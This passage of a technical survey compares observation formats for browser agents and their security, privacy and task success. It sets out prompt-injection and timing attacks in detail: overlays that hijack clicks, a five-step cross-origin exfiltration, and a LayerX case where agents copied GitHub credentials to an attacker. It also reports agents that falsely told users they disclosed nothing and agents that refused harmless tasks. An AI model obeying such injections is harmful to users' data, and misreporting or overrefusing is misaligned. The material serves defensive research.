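Overlapping elements are most dangerous when the model clicks by coordinates, because a transparent element on top of a button can receive the click without changing the screenshot. Numbered marks protect against this only if the software stores a reference to the element itself. If it stores the position of the element's box and clicks the centre, the browser still receives coordinates, even though the model chose a number.

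Some agents renumber the elements on a page at every step. The model's history may include "click 7" from two steps ago, when 7 was the search button. If an advert has since loaded above the button, 7 may now be something else. Software can prevent clicks on the wrong element by giving each observation its own set of identifiers and rejecting any from earlier observations.

All three methods can also find exactly the element the model chose and still take the agent somewhere unexpected, because the observation may leave out a link's address. This is called a concealed link destination. Neither a plain screenshot nor a marked one shows the address behind "Track your parcel". Better grounding can't fix this, because the model never had the address. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* includes tests of concealed destinations.

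Before clicking a link, the agent's software can read the link's address, which the model can't see, from the DOM and check whether the task needs that origin. This works for ordinary links, but a button that runs a script may have no address to read, and a permitted site may redirect the browser elsewhere. The software would therefore also have to check the destination when the browser tries to open it.

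### Between the screenshot and the click

The page can also change while the model is thinking. Security researchers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use", because a program checks something and then acts after it has changed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for browser agents. Let s₁ be the page when the agent observes it, s₂ the page when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that action a refers to on page s. The flaw occurs when

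Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

An agent can click the wrong thing even when no attacker is involved. On the Forbes home page, Jiang and colleagues found an advert that loads late and covers part of the area a reader might click. A person would notice the advert, but an agent working from an earlier screenshot clicks it.

Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. The attacker in their study owns the site and can choose when the page changes, but has no access to the user's computer. When the layout changed, seven agents clicked the wrong thing in every case. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use, resisted the attack because they tied each click to an element. Midscene, one of the seven, received structured page data but clicked by screen position, and failed like the screenshot agents.

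Tying the click to an element didn't help when the element stayed in place but its meaning changed. In one test, the user asked the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding. All ten agents failed.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* assumes a much stronger attacker, who already runs code in the user's desktop session, such as through a malicious application or browser extension. That attacker may be able to read files or alter pages without involving the agent, so the study is better evidence about timing than about a new way to break into a computer. Across ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the average time between screenshot and click was 6.51 seconds, and the shortest was 3.18 seconds.

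One attack raised a hidden window over a "Place Order" button one second after the screenshot. Claude clicked the attacker's window in all 45 trials, GPT-4o in 57.8% and Qwen3.6-plus in none, because the window was positioned for Claude's usual click and the other models aimed slightly lower. Another attack invisibly redirected the order form using a transparent layer over the whole page, so the exact position of the click didn't matter. It succeeded in 100% of trials with Claude and Qwen and 91.1% with GPT-4o.

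The study proposes a check just before each click. The software takes a new screenshot and compares the 160-by-160-pixel square around the target with the same area in the old one. It then compares the rest of the screen and looks for suspicious new windows. If any of these comparisons finds a significant change, the software cancels the click. The check takes less than a tenth of a second. With Claude, it stopped the attack in all 180 trials that used visible windows.

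The check stopped only one trial of the attacks with the transparent layer, and that was an accident caused by an unrelated animation. It missed the rest because the two screenshots were identical. The check may also interrupt ordinary browsing. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but it cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the screen outside the target area changes noticeably. On a 1920×1080 display, that is about the area of a 64-pixel square, so a small animated advert could cause a click to be cancelled.

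Jiang and colleagues check the DOM and the layout instead of the pixels. Their software records changes to elements, attributes, text and sizes while the model generates its next action, and cancels the action if any of those changes matter. In tests on one agent that had failed in all 14 cases, the software prevented every failure over ten runs of each case. A warning in the agent's prompt had made no difference. The check leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click, and harmless updates on busy pages can still trigger a cancellation.

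This kind of monitoring can catch some changes that leave no trace in a screenshot, such as a new link address. To close the remaining gap, Jiang and colleagues suggest a browser feature that would let an agent attach a condition to its click, for example about the target's identity or position. The browser would carry out the click only if the condition still held. This would not stop a click on a "Cancel" button whose script had been set to place the order from the start.

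## Private data and content from other sites in the observation

An observation can also leak information about the user. When the model runs on a company's servers, that company receives everything in the observation at every step, including parts the agent never uses. *WebPII* (Zhao, 2026) warns that screenshots expose personal data this way during routine use. The agent can also reveal the data to websites by typing it into a form or through what it clicks.

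### What each format includes

Suppose the user is logged in to the lamp shop and opens the account page. A form there contains the user's saved address, a box for a new password and a hidden token. The token is a random value that lets the shop check that a request came from its own page. A message from customer support appears further down. A frame from a payment company shows part of the user's card number, and the user's email is open in another tab.

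| Item | Full HTML | DOM summary | Accessibility tree | Screenshot of the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text typed or autofilled since loading | Usually not | If the software reads current values | Yes | Yes |
| Typed password | Usually not | If the software reads current values | As dots | As dots |
| Hidden form token | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Message further down the page | Yes | Usually | Yes | After scrolling |
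| Content of the payment frame | No | If the software reads frames | If the software reads frames | The visible part |
| The site's own notifications | Yes | Usually | Yes | If on the screen |
| Desktop notifications | No | No | No | No |
| Content of other tabs | No | No | No | No |

The HTML contains the saved address because the shop put it there, but it usually doesn't contain a card number that the browser filled in later, such as the one in the order page's card field. Software that reads the fields' current values gets the card number and the password's real characters, because the dots only change how the page displays the password. Chromium's accessibility code normally replaces the password with dots in the accessibility tree too.

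An anti-CSRF token in a hidden form field doesn't appear in the accessibility tree or the screenshot, but a DOM summary that keeps every form field may include it. The model doesn't need the token, because the browser submits it with the form, but an attacker who obtained it would have part of what is needed to forge a request in the user's name. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents reading the DOM can access sensitive data that the page doesn't display. A user who checks the screen for private information before starting the agent would miss this data.

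The payment frame is a separate document. The account page's HTML contains only the frame's address, but a screenshot includes whatever the frame displays. A capture of the whole screen can also include content from outside the page, such as the titles of other tabs or a message preview in a desktop notification.

A set-of-mark observation includes everything in its screenshot and the accompanying list. A hybrid agent exposes the most data because its provider receives both the screenshot and the text.

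### The same-origin policy

The same-origin policy lets a script on one page read data from another only if both pages have the same origin, meaning the same scheme, host and port. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that a page loaded over HTTP has a different origin from the same page over HTTPS, and that adding or dropping "www" also changes the origin. If a lamp shop's page displays a payment company's frame from a different origin, the shop's scripts can't read the card details inside it.

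The same-origin policy restricts scripts but lets users copy a number from one tab and paste it into another. An agent is software, but it reads pages as the user would, and text from several origins can end up in the same prompt. If the agent then types some of that text into a page, the browser treats it as ordinary input.

Data can leak from one site to another without an attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise a page and put the summary in a text box on the same page. If the page contains a frame from another site, the summary may include the frame's content, and the outer page then receives data that the browser blocks the page's scripts from reading. They tested five agentic browsers with six models and found such violations in all five, both with and without attacks.

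### Seven browsers compared

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes tests that Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran in January and February 2026 to find out which data each browser's agent could access. They built pages about a person called Alice and put a different animal in each place they wanted to test. They wrote on the outer page that Alice liked cats, and in a frame inside it that she liked horses. They put other animals in hidden text, in a second tab and far down the page. They then asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. When an agent failed a test, the researchers repeated it at least three times in new chats.

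| Agent | Frame from another origin | Tab from another origin | Hidden text | Typed text | Typed password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
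| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Atlas in Agent Mode could read typed text and passwords only in its "logged in" setting, which lets the agent use the user's cookies. A "No" result may mean that the software withheld the data or that the model refused to use it, and the tests couldn't always distinguish the two. The difference matters because a cleverer prompt might overcome a refusal but can't retrieve data that never reached the model.

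Firefox had the clearest restriction. Its agent received page content only when the user clicked a "Summarize page" button, and the user could see the resulting prompt, which contained the outer page's text but nothing from the frames. Copilot in Edge also excluded frame content, but it read every open tab without asking.

The results also suggest which formats the agents used. Every agent had access to text further down the main page, which a single screenshot would have left out. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome read only the visible part of a frame from another origin, so they probably got it from a screenshot. Gemini and Comet also read the part out of view. Both agents that could read the password must have used more than the pixels, and Claude reported using a tool that reads the DOM.

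An attack that uses these abilities to steal data across origins takes five steps:

1. The user opens a page containing a frame from another origin.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. The agent's software includes content from both origins in the observation.
4. An injection in one of them tells the model to type the summary into a form.
5. The form submits itself to the attacker.

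Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on Atlas in Agent Mode, with the outer page stealing from the frame and vice versa. Theft by the frame is more worrying because a malicious advert could steal from the page around it. Theft by the outer page is harder in practice because many sensitive sites block loading inside another site's frame, and cookie restrictions often prevent a framed site from identifying the user.

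Gemini, Claude and Comet also had the access the attack needs, but their models refused the simple injections in the tests. In those browsers, the separation between sites depended entirely on the model's resistance to injection. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The table describes these products in early 2026 and may not match current versions, since they change quickly.

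An agent can also retain data from pages it has left. Near the end of the experiments, Comet used past conversations and visits to list animals from several of the test pages. A format that exposes little of the current page doesn't protect data that the model received earlier and still has in its history.

### Credentials that left through another site

The security company LayerX demonstrated a similar leak across two pages. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a malicious page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. After solving it, the agent received an instruction to open a link to another page and copy the contents of a text box. The link redirected the browser to the victim's work repository on GitHub, where the victim was logged in. The agent copied login credentials from the repository and sent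 them to the attacker.

LayerX reported that this worked on all six products it tested. SecurityWeek lists them as ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. None of the agents flagged the theft.

The browser opened the GitHub repository with the user's cookies, as it would for any link, so the credentials entered the observation as ordinary page content. The agent then passed them to the attacker, whose page never had to read GitHub itself. Changing the observation format would probably not have helped, because the credentials were in a file that the page displayed, and both a screenshot and the page's text would have included them.

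LayerX sells security software for AI browsers, as its press release on CIO Influence shows, so it has an interest in alarming results. The file in the test was harmless, and the reports give no success rate over repeated attempts. A single success still shows that a product allows the transfer. Mascellino reports that, according to LayerX, OpenAI had fixed the problem, Anthropic's attempted fix had failed and Perplexity had closed the report without acting.

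LayerX recommends that browsers ask the user before an agent reads from a logged-in account. SOPGuard, a system by Wang, Chen and colleagues, instead checks when the agent writes. It labels data with its origin, carries the label over to any text the model produces from that data, and asks the user before the agent writes the text into a page with a different origin. This reduced violations to zero on the team's own benchmark and added 2% to 6% to running time. The protection still depends on the user reading the warning, and people who see many warnings tend to approve them without looking.

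### Data the task didn't need

Agents also reveal private data on sites that aren't malicious. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 246 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. Each task came with a document, such as a chat or an email thread, that mixed useful information with private facts the agent didn't need. In one example, an agent asked to comment on a colleague's code also mentioned another person's upcoming absence.

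The test compared agents that received only the accessibility tree with agents that also received a marked screenshot:

| Model | Kept private data out, tree only | Kept private data out, tree and marks | Task success, tree only | Task success, tree and marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.6% | 63.8% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.7% | 54.1% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.2% | 74.8% | 45.5% | 48.0% |
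| Llama 3.2 90B | 88.2% | 77.6% | 33.3% | 32.1% |

The format made almost no difference to privacy for the three GPT models. This isn't surprising, because the private facts were in the user's document, which the models received either way. The benchmark therefore measures how agents use private data they already have and can't show which format exposes more of a page.

Privacy instructions with worked examples raised GPT-4o's privacy score from 63.8% to 91.5% and lowered its task success from 45.5% to 41.5%. Some agents became too cautious and refused harmless tasks, such as commenting on a post.

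AgentDAM's evaluators checked the text of the agent's actions, but clicks can reveal private facts too. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran shopping agents 1,080 times on the live Amazon and eBay sites. An agent looking for glucose test strips, for instance, might reveal that the user is divorced by typing that into the search box or clicking a filter that mentions divorce. Clicks, scrolling and other navigation revealed facts irrelevant to the task about five times as often as typed text did. Part of the gap may be because agents click and scroll more than they type. A language model also judged what an observer could infer, and it may have made mistakes.

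*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fact from one site could affect what an agent clicked on another. In one task, the agent read a trade union's member list and then registered the user for a community event. The event page offered registration through the union, through other organisations or as an individual. The user had told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website, but agents that had read about the user's union membership chose the union's option in 90.3% of sessions.

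If S is the private fact, O the agent's choice and V everything else the second site knows, information leaks when

Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v)

for some choice o and two possible facts s and s′. The second site can then learn about the user from the choice alone, although no script has crossed between origins. Across 9,760 sessions with six models, agents that had read a private fact revealed it in 61.1%. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. SOPGuard checks text that an agent writes, so it might not catch a leak that consists of a click.

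A site can encourage disclosure by adding fields to a form. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses visible optional fields, unlike Liao and colleagues' invisible ones, with friendly text suggesting that extra details will avoid delays. The form also requires something the user didn't provide, such as an order number. The agent searches the user's account for it, picks up other private data in the process and may enter some of that data in the optional fields.

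Unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37% across three agent frameworks. The definition is strict, since it counts disclosure in any optional field as unauthorised, even if some users would willingly fill it in. When a job application required an email address that the user hadn't supplied, three models invented one instead of looking for it.

When instructed to use only approved sources, agents completed only 30% of tasks and still disclosed unauthorised data in 77% of those. Checking each field just before submission removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering task success further. However, Cheong and colleagues had decided in advance which fields each task needed, and a commercial product would have to work this out from the user's request. The check also comes too late to keep the data from the model's provider.

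### Masking text and masking pixels

Redaction removes private data before the model receives it. Roh and colleagues found that deleting irrelevant facts from the user's request raised task success by up to 17.9%, so privacy and performance don't always conflict. But they deleted the facts by hand, knowing which were irrelevant. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o filter the user's document before the task, the results were unsatisfactory.

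A form field is the easiest part of a page to redact. Its markup often identifies it as a password or card number, and its value is a separate string that software can replace with a placeholder such as "[card number]". On the lamp page, the agent can cancel the order without knowing the digits. If a task requires the number, the model can choose the field and the software can insert the real value. This also works for a half-typed value, because the software replaces whatever the field contains.

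Private facts in ordinary sentences are harder to find. Zhang and colleagues' PrivWeb uses a model on the user's own computer to find and anonymise private data before the agent reads it. In the test, PrivWeb detected 75.4% of private data on average, but it found all the addresses and health information.

Software must locate the private data in a screenshot before it can mask it. A mask that is too small leaves digits visible, and one that is too large may cover a button the agent needs. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on screenshots from 241 agent sessions. On desktop screens, the models correctly judged whether a screenshot contained private data 63.3% of the time, but they located only 13.5% of the private items. On Android, where screens are less crowded, the figures were 89.0% and 52.9%.

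A specialised detector does better. Zhao trained one on synthetic shopping pages, including images of partly completed forms, and tested it on Amazon layouts it hadn't seen. It scored 0.753 out of 1, compared with 0.357 for the best method that extracted text first. The score covers product descriptions and pictures as well as private data. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover, so a mask based on a correct box could still leave part of a card number showing.

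Software with access to the DOM can avoid much of this difficulty by getting the text's location from the browser, which is how Zhao labelled the training images. That doesn't work for words inside a photo or a canvas, and the software needs separate access to a frame from another origin.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded sessions with private regions masked and had another model compare each new plan with the original. Commercial models kept most of their plans' meaning on Android but did worse on desktop screens, and most open models lost more of it. The replay didn't test whether agents could finish the tasks.

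Covering names and card numbers may not make a user anonymous. Zhao cites research in which four card purchases, described only by shop and date, were enough to identify 90% of 1.1 million people. An order history contains the same kind of information, and an agent handling a return may need to read it.

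## Task success by observation format

Masking private data can remove information the agent needs, and a narrower observation format can remove even more. Leaving out HTML attributes, or all of the page's text, blocks some of the ways an attacker can reach the model. Benign task success measures how much the missing information hurts the agent's ordinary work. The effect varies greatly between models, and a format that suited older models can limit newer ones.

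### Why trees and marks became standard

Early agents had to use short formats. Pages in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the workplace software platform ServiceNow, contain 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of HTML, according to *Read More, Think More*, and early language models couldn't accept inputs that long. The accessibility tree was short enough, and Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) built an agent for live websites around it in *WebCanvas*. Their best model completed 23.1% of the test tasks.

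On the popular WebVoyager benchmark, the *WebVoyager* agent completed 59.1% of 643 tasks with screenshots carrying numbered marks and 44.3% with text, according to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026). Early results on OSWorld's desktop tasks differed little by format. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) lists these success rates: 11.7% for GPT-4 with the accessibility tree, 11.5% for GPT-4V with marks, and 11.4% for GPT-4V with a screenshot and the tree.

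### Full HTML against the accessibility tree

*Read More, Think More*, published in April 2026, tested whether short formats still help. The researchers ran each model on 330 WorkArena tasks, such as ordering an item or filtering a list, with up to 15 steps per task. The model always chose elements by identifier, and only the observation changed:

| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
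|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | No image input |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | No image input |
| Input tokens per step (GPT-5.1, high effort) | 6,720 | 56,653 | 7,446 |

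Compared with the tree, HTML raised task success for the stronger models and lowered it for the weaker ones. GPT-5.1 gained 17.5 points from HTML but used more than eight times as many tokens per step. Adding a screenshot to the tree took few extra tokens but raised GPT-5.1's success by only 3.9 points.

To help explain the results, the researchers counted grounding errors, which are actions the browser rejected. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b named nonexistent elements much more often, probably because it lost track of identifiers in the long input. GPT-5.1 made this error hardly more often with HTML, and fewer of its clicks landed on an overlapping element. The HTML included each element's `z-index`, a styling value that helps determine which element is on top. The researchers suspect that the stronger models used this value, but they didn't test this by removing it.

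If they are right, a designer might get part of the benefit without sending the full HTML. The software could query the browser for the element on top at a given point and add the result to the tree. That result would be harder for a site owner to fake than a label.

The gain was also concentrated in a few kinds of task. Filtering and sorting lists accounted for 15.5 points of GPT-5.1's 17.5-point gain, and filtering alone accounted for 11.8 of Claude's 14.6. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with HTML when filling in forms. An agent that mainly completes checkouts might therefore gain little.

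Some of the difference came from how the text was laid out. The main test used tags for the HTML and indentation for the tree. When both used tags, GPT-5.1's gain from HTML fell to 13.3 points. When both used indentation, Gemini's gain fell from 11.2 points to 2.7.

All these tasks ran on one platform, so the results may not hold for shops or forums. The main comparison also had no screenshot-only condition, so it doesn't measure how much worse an agent would do without page text.

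Designers can also include earlier observations in the model's context. Adding nine past trees raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 55.8% to 58.8%, using 39,011 tokens per step. Sending only the changes between trees gave the same success rate with 13,670 tokens. With either method, an attacker's text may remain in the context after the agent has left the page that contained it.

### How little of a page a step needs

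In May 2026 the same group published a method for finding out which parts of a page matter. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, define the minimal failure set as the smallest set of page elements whose removal makes a task fail. They count each tag, attribute and piece of text separately. If H is the page's HTML at one step of a successful run, and f(X) = 1 when removing X makes the agent fail, then

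X* = the smallest X ⊆ H for which f(X) = 1

Testing every possible X would take far too many runs, so they approximated it:

1. They recorded successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, and had the model list the elements it relied on at each step.
2. They removed all the listed elements at one step and let the agent continue. They kept the case only if the agent failed twice.
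3. They put groups of elements back, checking each time whether the agent still went wrong, until every element left in the set was necessary for the failure.

With these sets, they could score any method R that shortens a page. Coverage is the share of cases in which the shortened page R(H) still contains the whole minimal failure set. The reduction ratio is the average of |R(H)| / |H|, measured in characters, so a low ratio means the method removed much of the page.

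Suppose the lamp task supplies two cases. In the first, the page has 10,000 characters and the minimal failure set is the review about flickering. In the second, the page has 20,000 characters and the minimal failure set is the word "Cancel" on the button. A program shortens each page to 2,000 characters, keeping the review in the first case but losing "Cancel" in the second. The program's coverage is 50%, and its reduction ratio is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15.

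Coverage predicted task success well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 configurations of 11 methods on WorkArena. Computing coverage took 48 minutes, while running the agents took 232 hours.

The 59 sets from WorkArena contained 1.93 elements on average, and 80% contained just one. The elements in a set are necessary but may not be enough on their own, since a model that received only the word "Cancel" would have no button to click. The average also leaves out steps where the agent coped with the loss of elements. Only 81 of the 321 sampled steps got past the second stage, which suggests that pages often repeat information or give the agent another chance later.

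The pruning results are better evidence of how much a designer can remove. Enomoto and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite a pruning program, rewarding versions that kept the whole minimal failure set while cutting the page to a fifth of its size or less. The resulting program kept buttons, links, form fields and menu options, along with elements that shared words with the task or the agent's earlier actions. It kept only 18 kinds of attribute, including `aria-label` and `alt`.

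On WorkArena, this program kept 18.3% of the characters. Task success with Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, fell from 48.5% to 40.9%, and the time per step fell from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds. The test had only 33 tasks, each run twice, so the true effect on task success could range from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 6. Methods that use another language model to select what to keep, such as FocusAgent, could take longer than sending the whole page.

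A filter can therefore discard most of a page, including many of the places where an attacker could hide an instruction, and the agent can still complete most of the tasks it could before. But the part to keep is hard to predict. Removing text reduced coverage by far the most on WebLinx, a second benchmark, while attributes such as `value`, `id` and `class` mattered much more on WorkArena.

Two cases show how sensible filtering rules can fail. In one, the agent had to choose the date format "dd/MM/yyyy", but a search for words from the task missed it because it shares no words with the request. In the other, the agent needed a `class` attribute, a label programmers use mainly for styling, on a neighbouring menu. The pruning program dropped the attribute, and the agent clicked the wrong control. A filter that kept only visible text would also have removed it.

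Relevant text isn't necessarily trustworthy. In the lamp example, the text the agent needs is a stranger's review. An attacker who guesses the user's task can include words from that task in a planted sentence, which would make the pruning program more likely to keep it.

### Grouping a page into regions

Kwon and Lee shorten the accessibility tree by summarizing whole regions, such as a search form or a list of reviews, that the task doesn't need. In Region4Web, one small model divides the tree into regions, and another describes each region's purpose and current state. A companion system, PageDigest, then uses the agent's own model to select the regions the task needs. It sends those in full and reduces each of the others to a statement of its purpose. While the agent stays on the page, PageDigest updates this digest with any changes.

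Across four models on WebArena's 812 tasks, PageDigest shortened the average observation by 43%, from 6,437 to 3,671 tokens, and task success rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 45.2% to 47.5%, although it fell on the forum and content management system tasks. In a test with 165 tasks, PageDigest raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 48.5% to 53.9%. A version that selected individual elements lowered it to 46.1%, even though its observations were almost as short.

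GPT-5.1 improved on WorkArena with a much longer observation and on WebArena with a shorter one. The benchmarks differ, but both observations included information that an ordinary tree lacks about how the parts of the page relate to each other, and that information may matter more than length.

PageDigest also includes a command that shows the agent the full tree until it leaves the page. Agents used it in 38.1% of tasks. The command is a reasonable safeguard against removing too much, but it stops PageDigest from working as a security boundary, since the model can restore everything the software removed. A model that has read the page also writes the descriptions of the other regions, so an attacker's text could influence them.

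### Giving up page text

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, provide the missing comparison with screenshots. Their 2,910 short tasks each test one part of an interface, such as a date picker or a table filter, and a person typically needs two steps. Three of the formats used the same agent software, and the first of them was a hybrid:

| Model | Screenshot and tree | Numbered marks | Screenshot only |
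|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |

Removing the tree lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 34 points but slightly raised GPT-5.4's. Numbered marks helped models that were poor at giving coordinates, but both GPT-5.4 models did better without them. The marks may only add clutter for a capable model.

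GPT-5.4 did better with plain screenshots than with the tree on uncluttered pages, but worse on busier ones. With no clutter, it completed 86.1% of tasks from screenshots and 81.6% with the tree. With medium clutter, it completed 72.6% from screenshots and 82.3% with the tree. Pages full of adverts and comments are often cluttered, so a screenshot-only agent's success rate may fall most on sites where strangers supply much of the content.

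Longer tasks produced a much wider gap between page text and screenshots. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) ran 519 tasks on copies of seven websites. On the unmodified sites, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72.1% of tasks with page text and 28.1% with screenshots alone. The corresponding rates were 54.5% and 33.7% for Opus 4.7, and 61.3% and 10.2% for GPT-5.4.

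These gaps are too large to attribute to the format alone. The text agents ran in Browser Use and the screenshot agents in BrowserGym, which offer the model different tools. Errors also accumulate over a long task. Guan and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at each of five critical steps 80% of the time has only about a 33% chance of finishing. But GPT-5.4 handled single components slightly better from pixels than with the tree, so accumulated errors can't easily explain why it scored 51 points lower from pixels on whole tasks. The agent software probably accounts for much of the difference.

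The two groups also failed in different ways when Yin and colleagues altered the sites, for instance by showing a "Saved" message when nothing had been saved. In 75% of their failures, the text agents declared the run finished when a required change was missing. Most of the screenshot agents' failures came from trouble carrying out actions, such as repeating a click that had no effect.

### Time per step

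A longer observation takes the model more time to read. In the WorkArena test of the pruning program, the model took 47.3 of the 65.7 seconds per step with full HTML and 11.7 of the 30.2 seconds with the pruned page. Most of the remaining time went to operating the browser, which pruning didn't affect.

Building the observation can also be slow. Abhyankar and colleagues found that generating an accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds on OSWorld, and drawing numbered marks added little time. Their trees covered desktop applications, including office programs with thousands of entries, so a typical web page may take less time.

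A slower format can still save time if the agent needs fewer steps. In the one Chrome task sampled, the agent took 11 steps with a screenshot, 8 with a screenshot and tree, and 17 with marks added. In a spreadsheet task, adding the tree raised the number of steps from 14 to 50, and adding marks brought it down to 10. The effect varies, but one task per application is too few to show which format is fastest.

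A lightweight observation can still make a task slow if the model has difficulty using it. On ComponentBench, GPT-5 mini using pixels alone took 21.5 times as long as a person. The fastest combination, GPT-5.4 mini with numbered marks, still took 3.7 times as long as a person.

### Live sites and newer models

Screenshot-only agents now get high scores on some live websites. GPT-5.4 completed 92.8% of the 300 public-website tasks in Online-Mind2Web, according to Aigazine. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Browser Use, which can also read page text, at 97.0%, but notes that different judges scored the two results.

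Scores on live sites also depend on which tasks researchers count. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that one agent's score on WebVoyager's tasks rose from 60.3% to 69.2% after researchers removed tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from their network. That change is larger than many of the differences between formats.

WebRetriever is harder because the agent has to operate a live site and return an exact answer. On its leaderboard, Anthropic's screenshot-based computer-use agent completed 47% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a related 2026 challenge, scoring 57.0 out of 100 on a different set of tasks.

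Han used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout and raised the score from 31.0 to 57.0 by improving the software around it. In an early version, Claude received a smaller image than the software had sent, and the software failed to convert the coordinates back. Every click landed at three-quarters of its intended distance from the top left corner. The version that fixed this solved 20 of the 24 practice tasks, up from 8, although it also included other changes. A low score for a screenshot-only agent may therefore reflect a fault in its software and reveal little about the format.

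WebFovea also shows how hard it is to avoid using the DOM. The model received no DOM or accessibility tree, but the software used the DOM to operate dropdown menus and check whether clicks had worked. The model could also request up to 600 characters of page text, five times per task, to verify a value it had read from the screenshot. Each request could bring hidden text back into the observation. *Structured Interaction, Visual Localization, and Robust Execution for Complex Web Tasks* (2026) describes another entry in the challenge, which used both the accessibility tree and screenshots.

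No published study appears to have compared formats using models released in the second half of 2026, so it isn't known whether full HTML still helps the strongest models as much as it helped GPT-5.1. Recent tests often use screenshots alone. *OS-Omni* (November 2026), a benchmark, does so in its main results because screenshots are available on every platform, while some applications don't provide a clean tree.

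The closest evidence comes from desktop tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August without an accessibility tree. It has no matching result with the tree, but adding page text could raise that score by at most 14 points.

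## Attack success by observation format

A format that helps an agent finish its tasks may also make the agent easier to redirect. The most direct test runs the same attacks on the same model and changes only the observation format, but few researchers have done this. Most security studies use a single format, and studies that use different formats usually also differ in the model, the attacker and the definition of success.

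### Injected text with and without a screenshot

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one such change as a side experiment to a larger benchmark in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They used copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, Amazon, DoorDash and Upwork, and paired 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injections each, for 630 combinations. Each injection combined one of seven persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority, with one of five known ways to manipulate a language model. They placed the text in a field that users can edit, such as a review or an event's location, with a button or link to another site. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the button or link.

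In the main test, six models read only the accessibility tree:

| Model | Benign task success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

These rates may overstate what an ordinary reviewer could achieve, because a well-run site wouldn't let a reviewer add a working button. Buttons accounted for 735 of the 948 successful attacks. When Korgul and colleagues directly compared buttons and links on one email task, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links.

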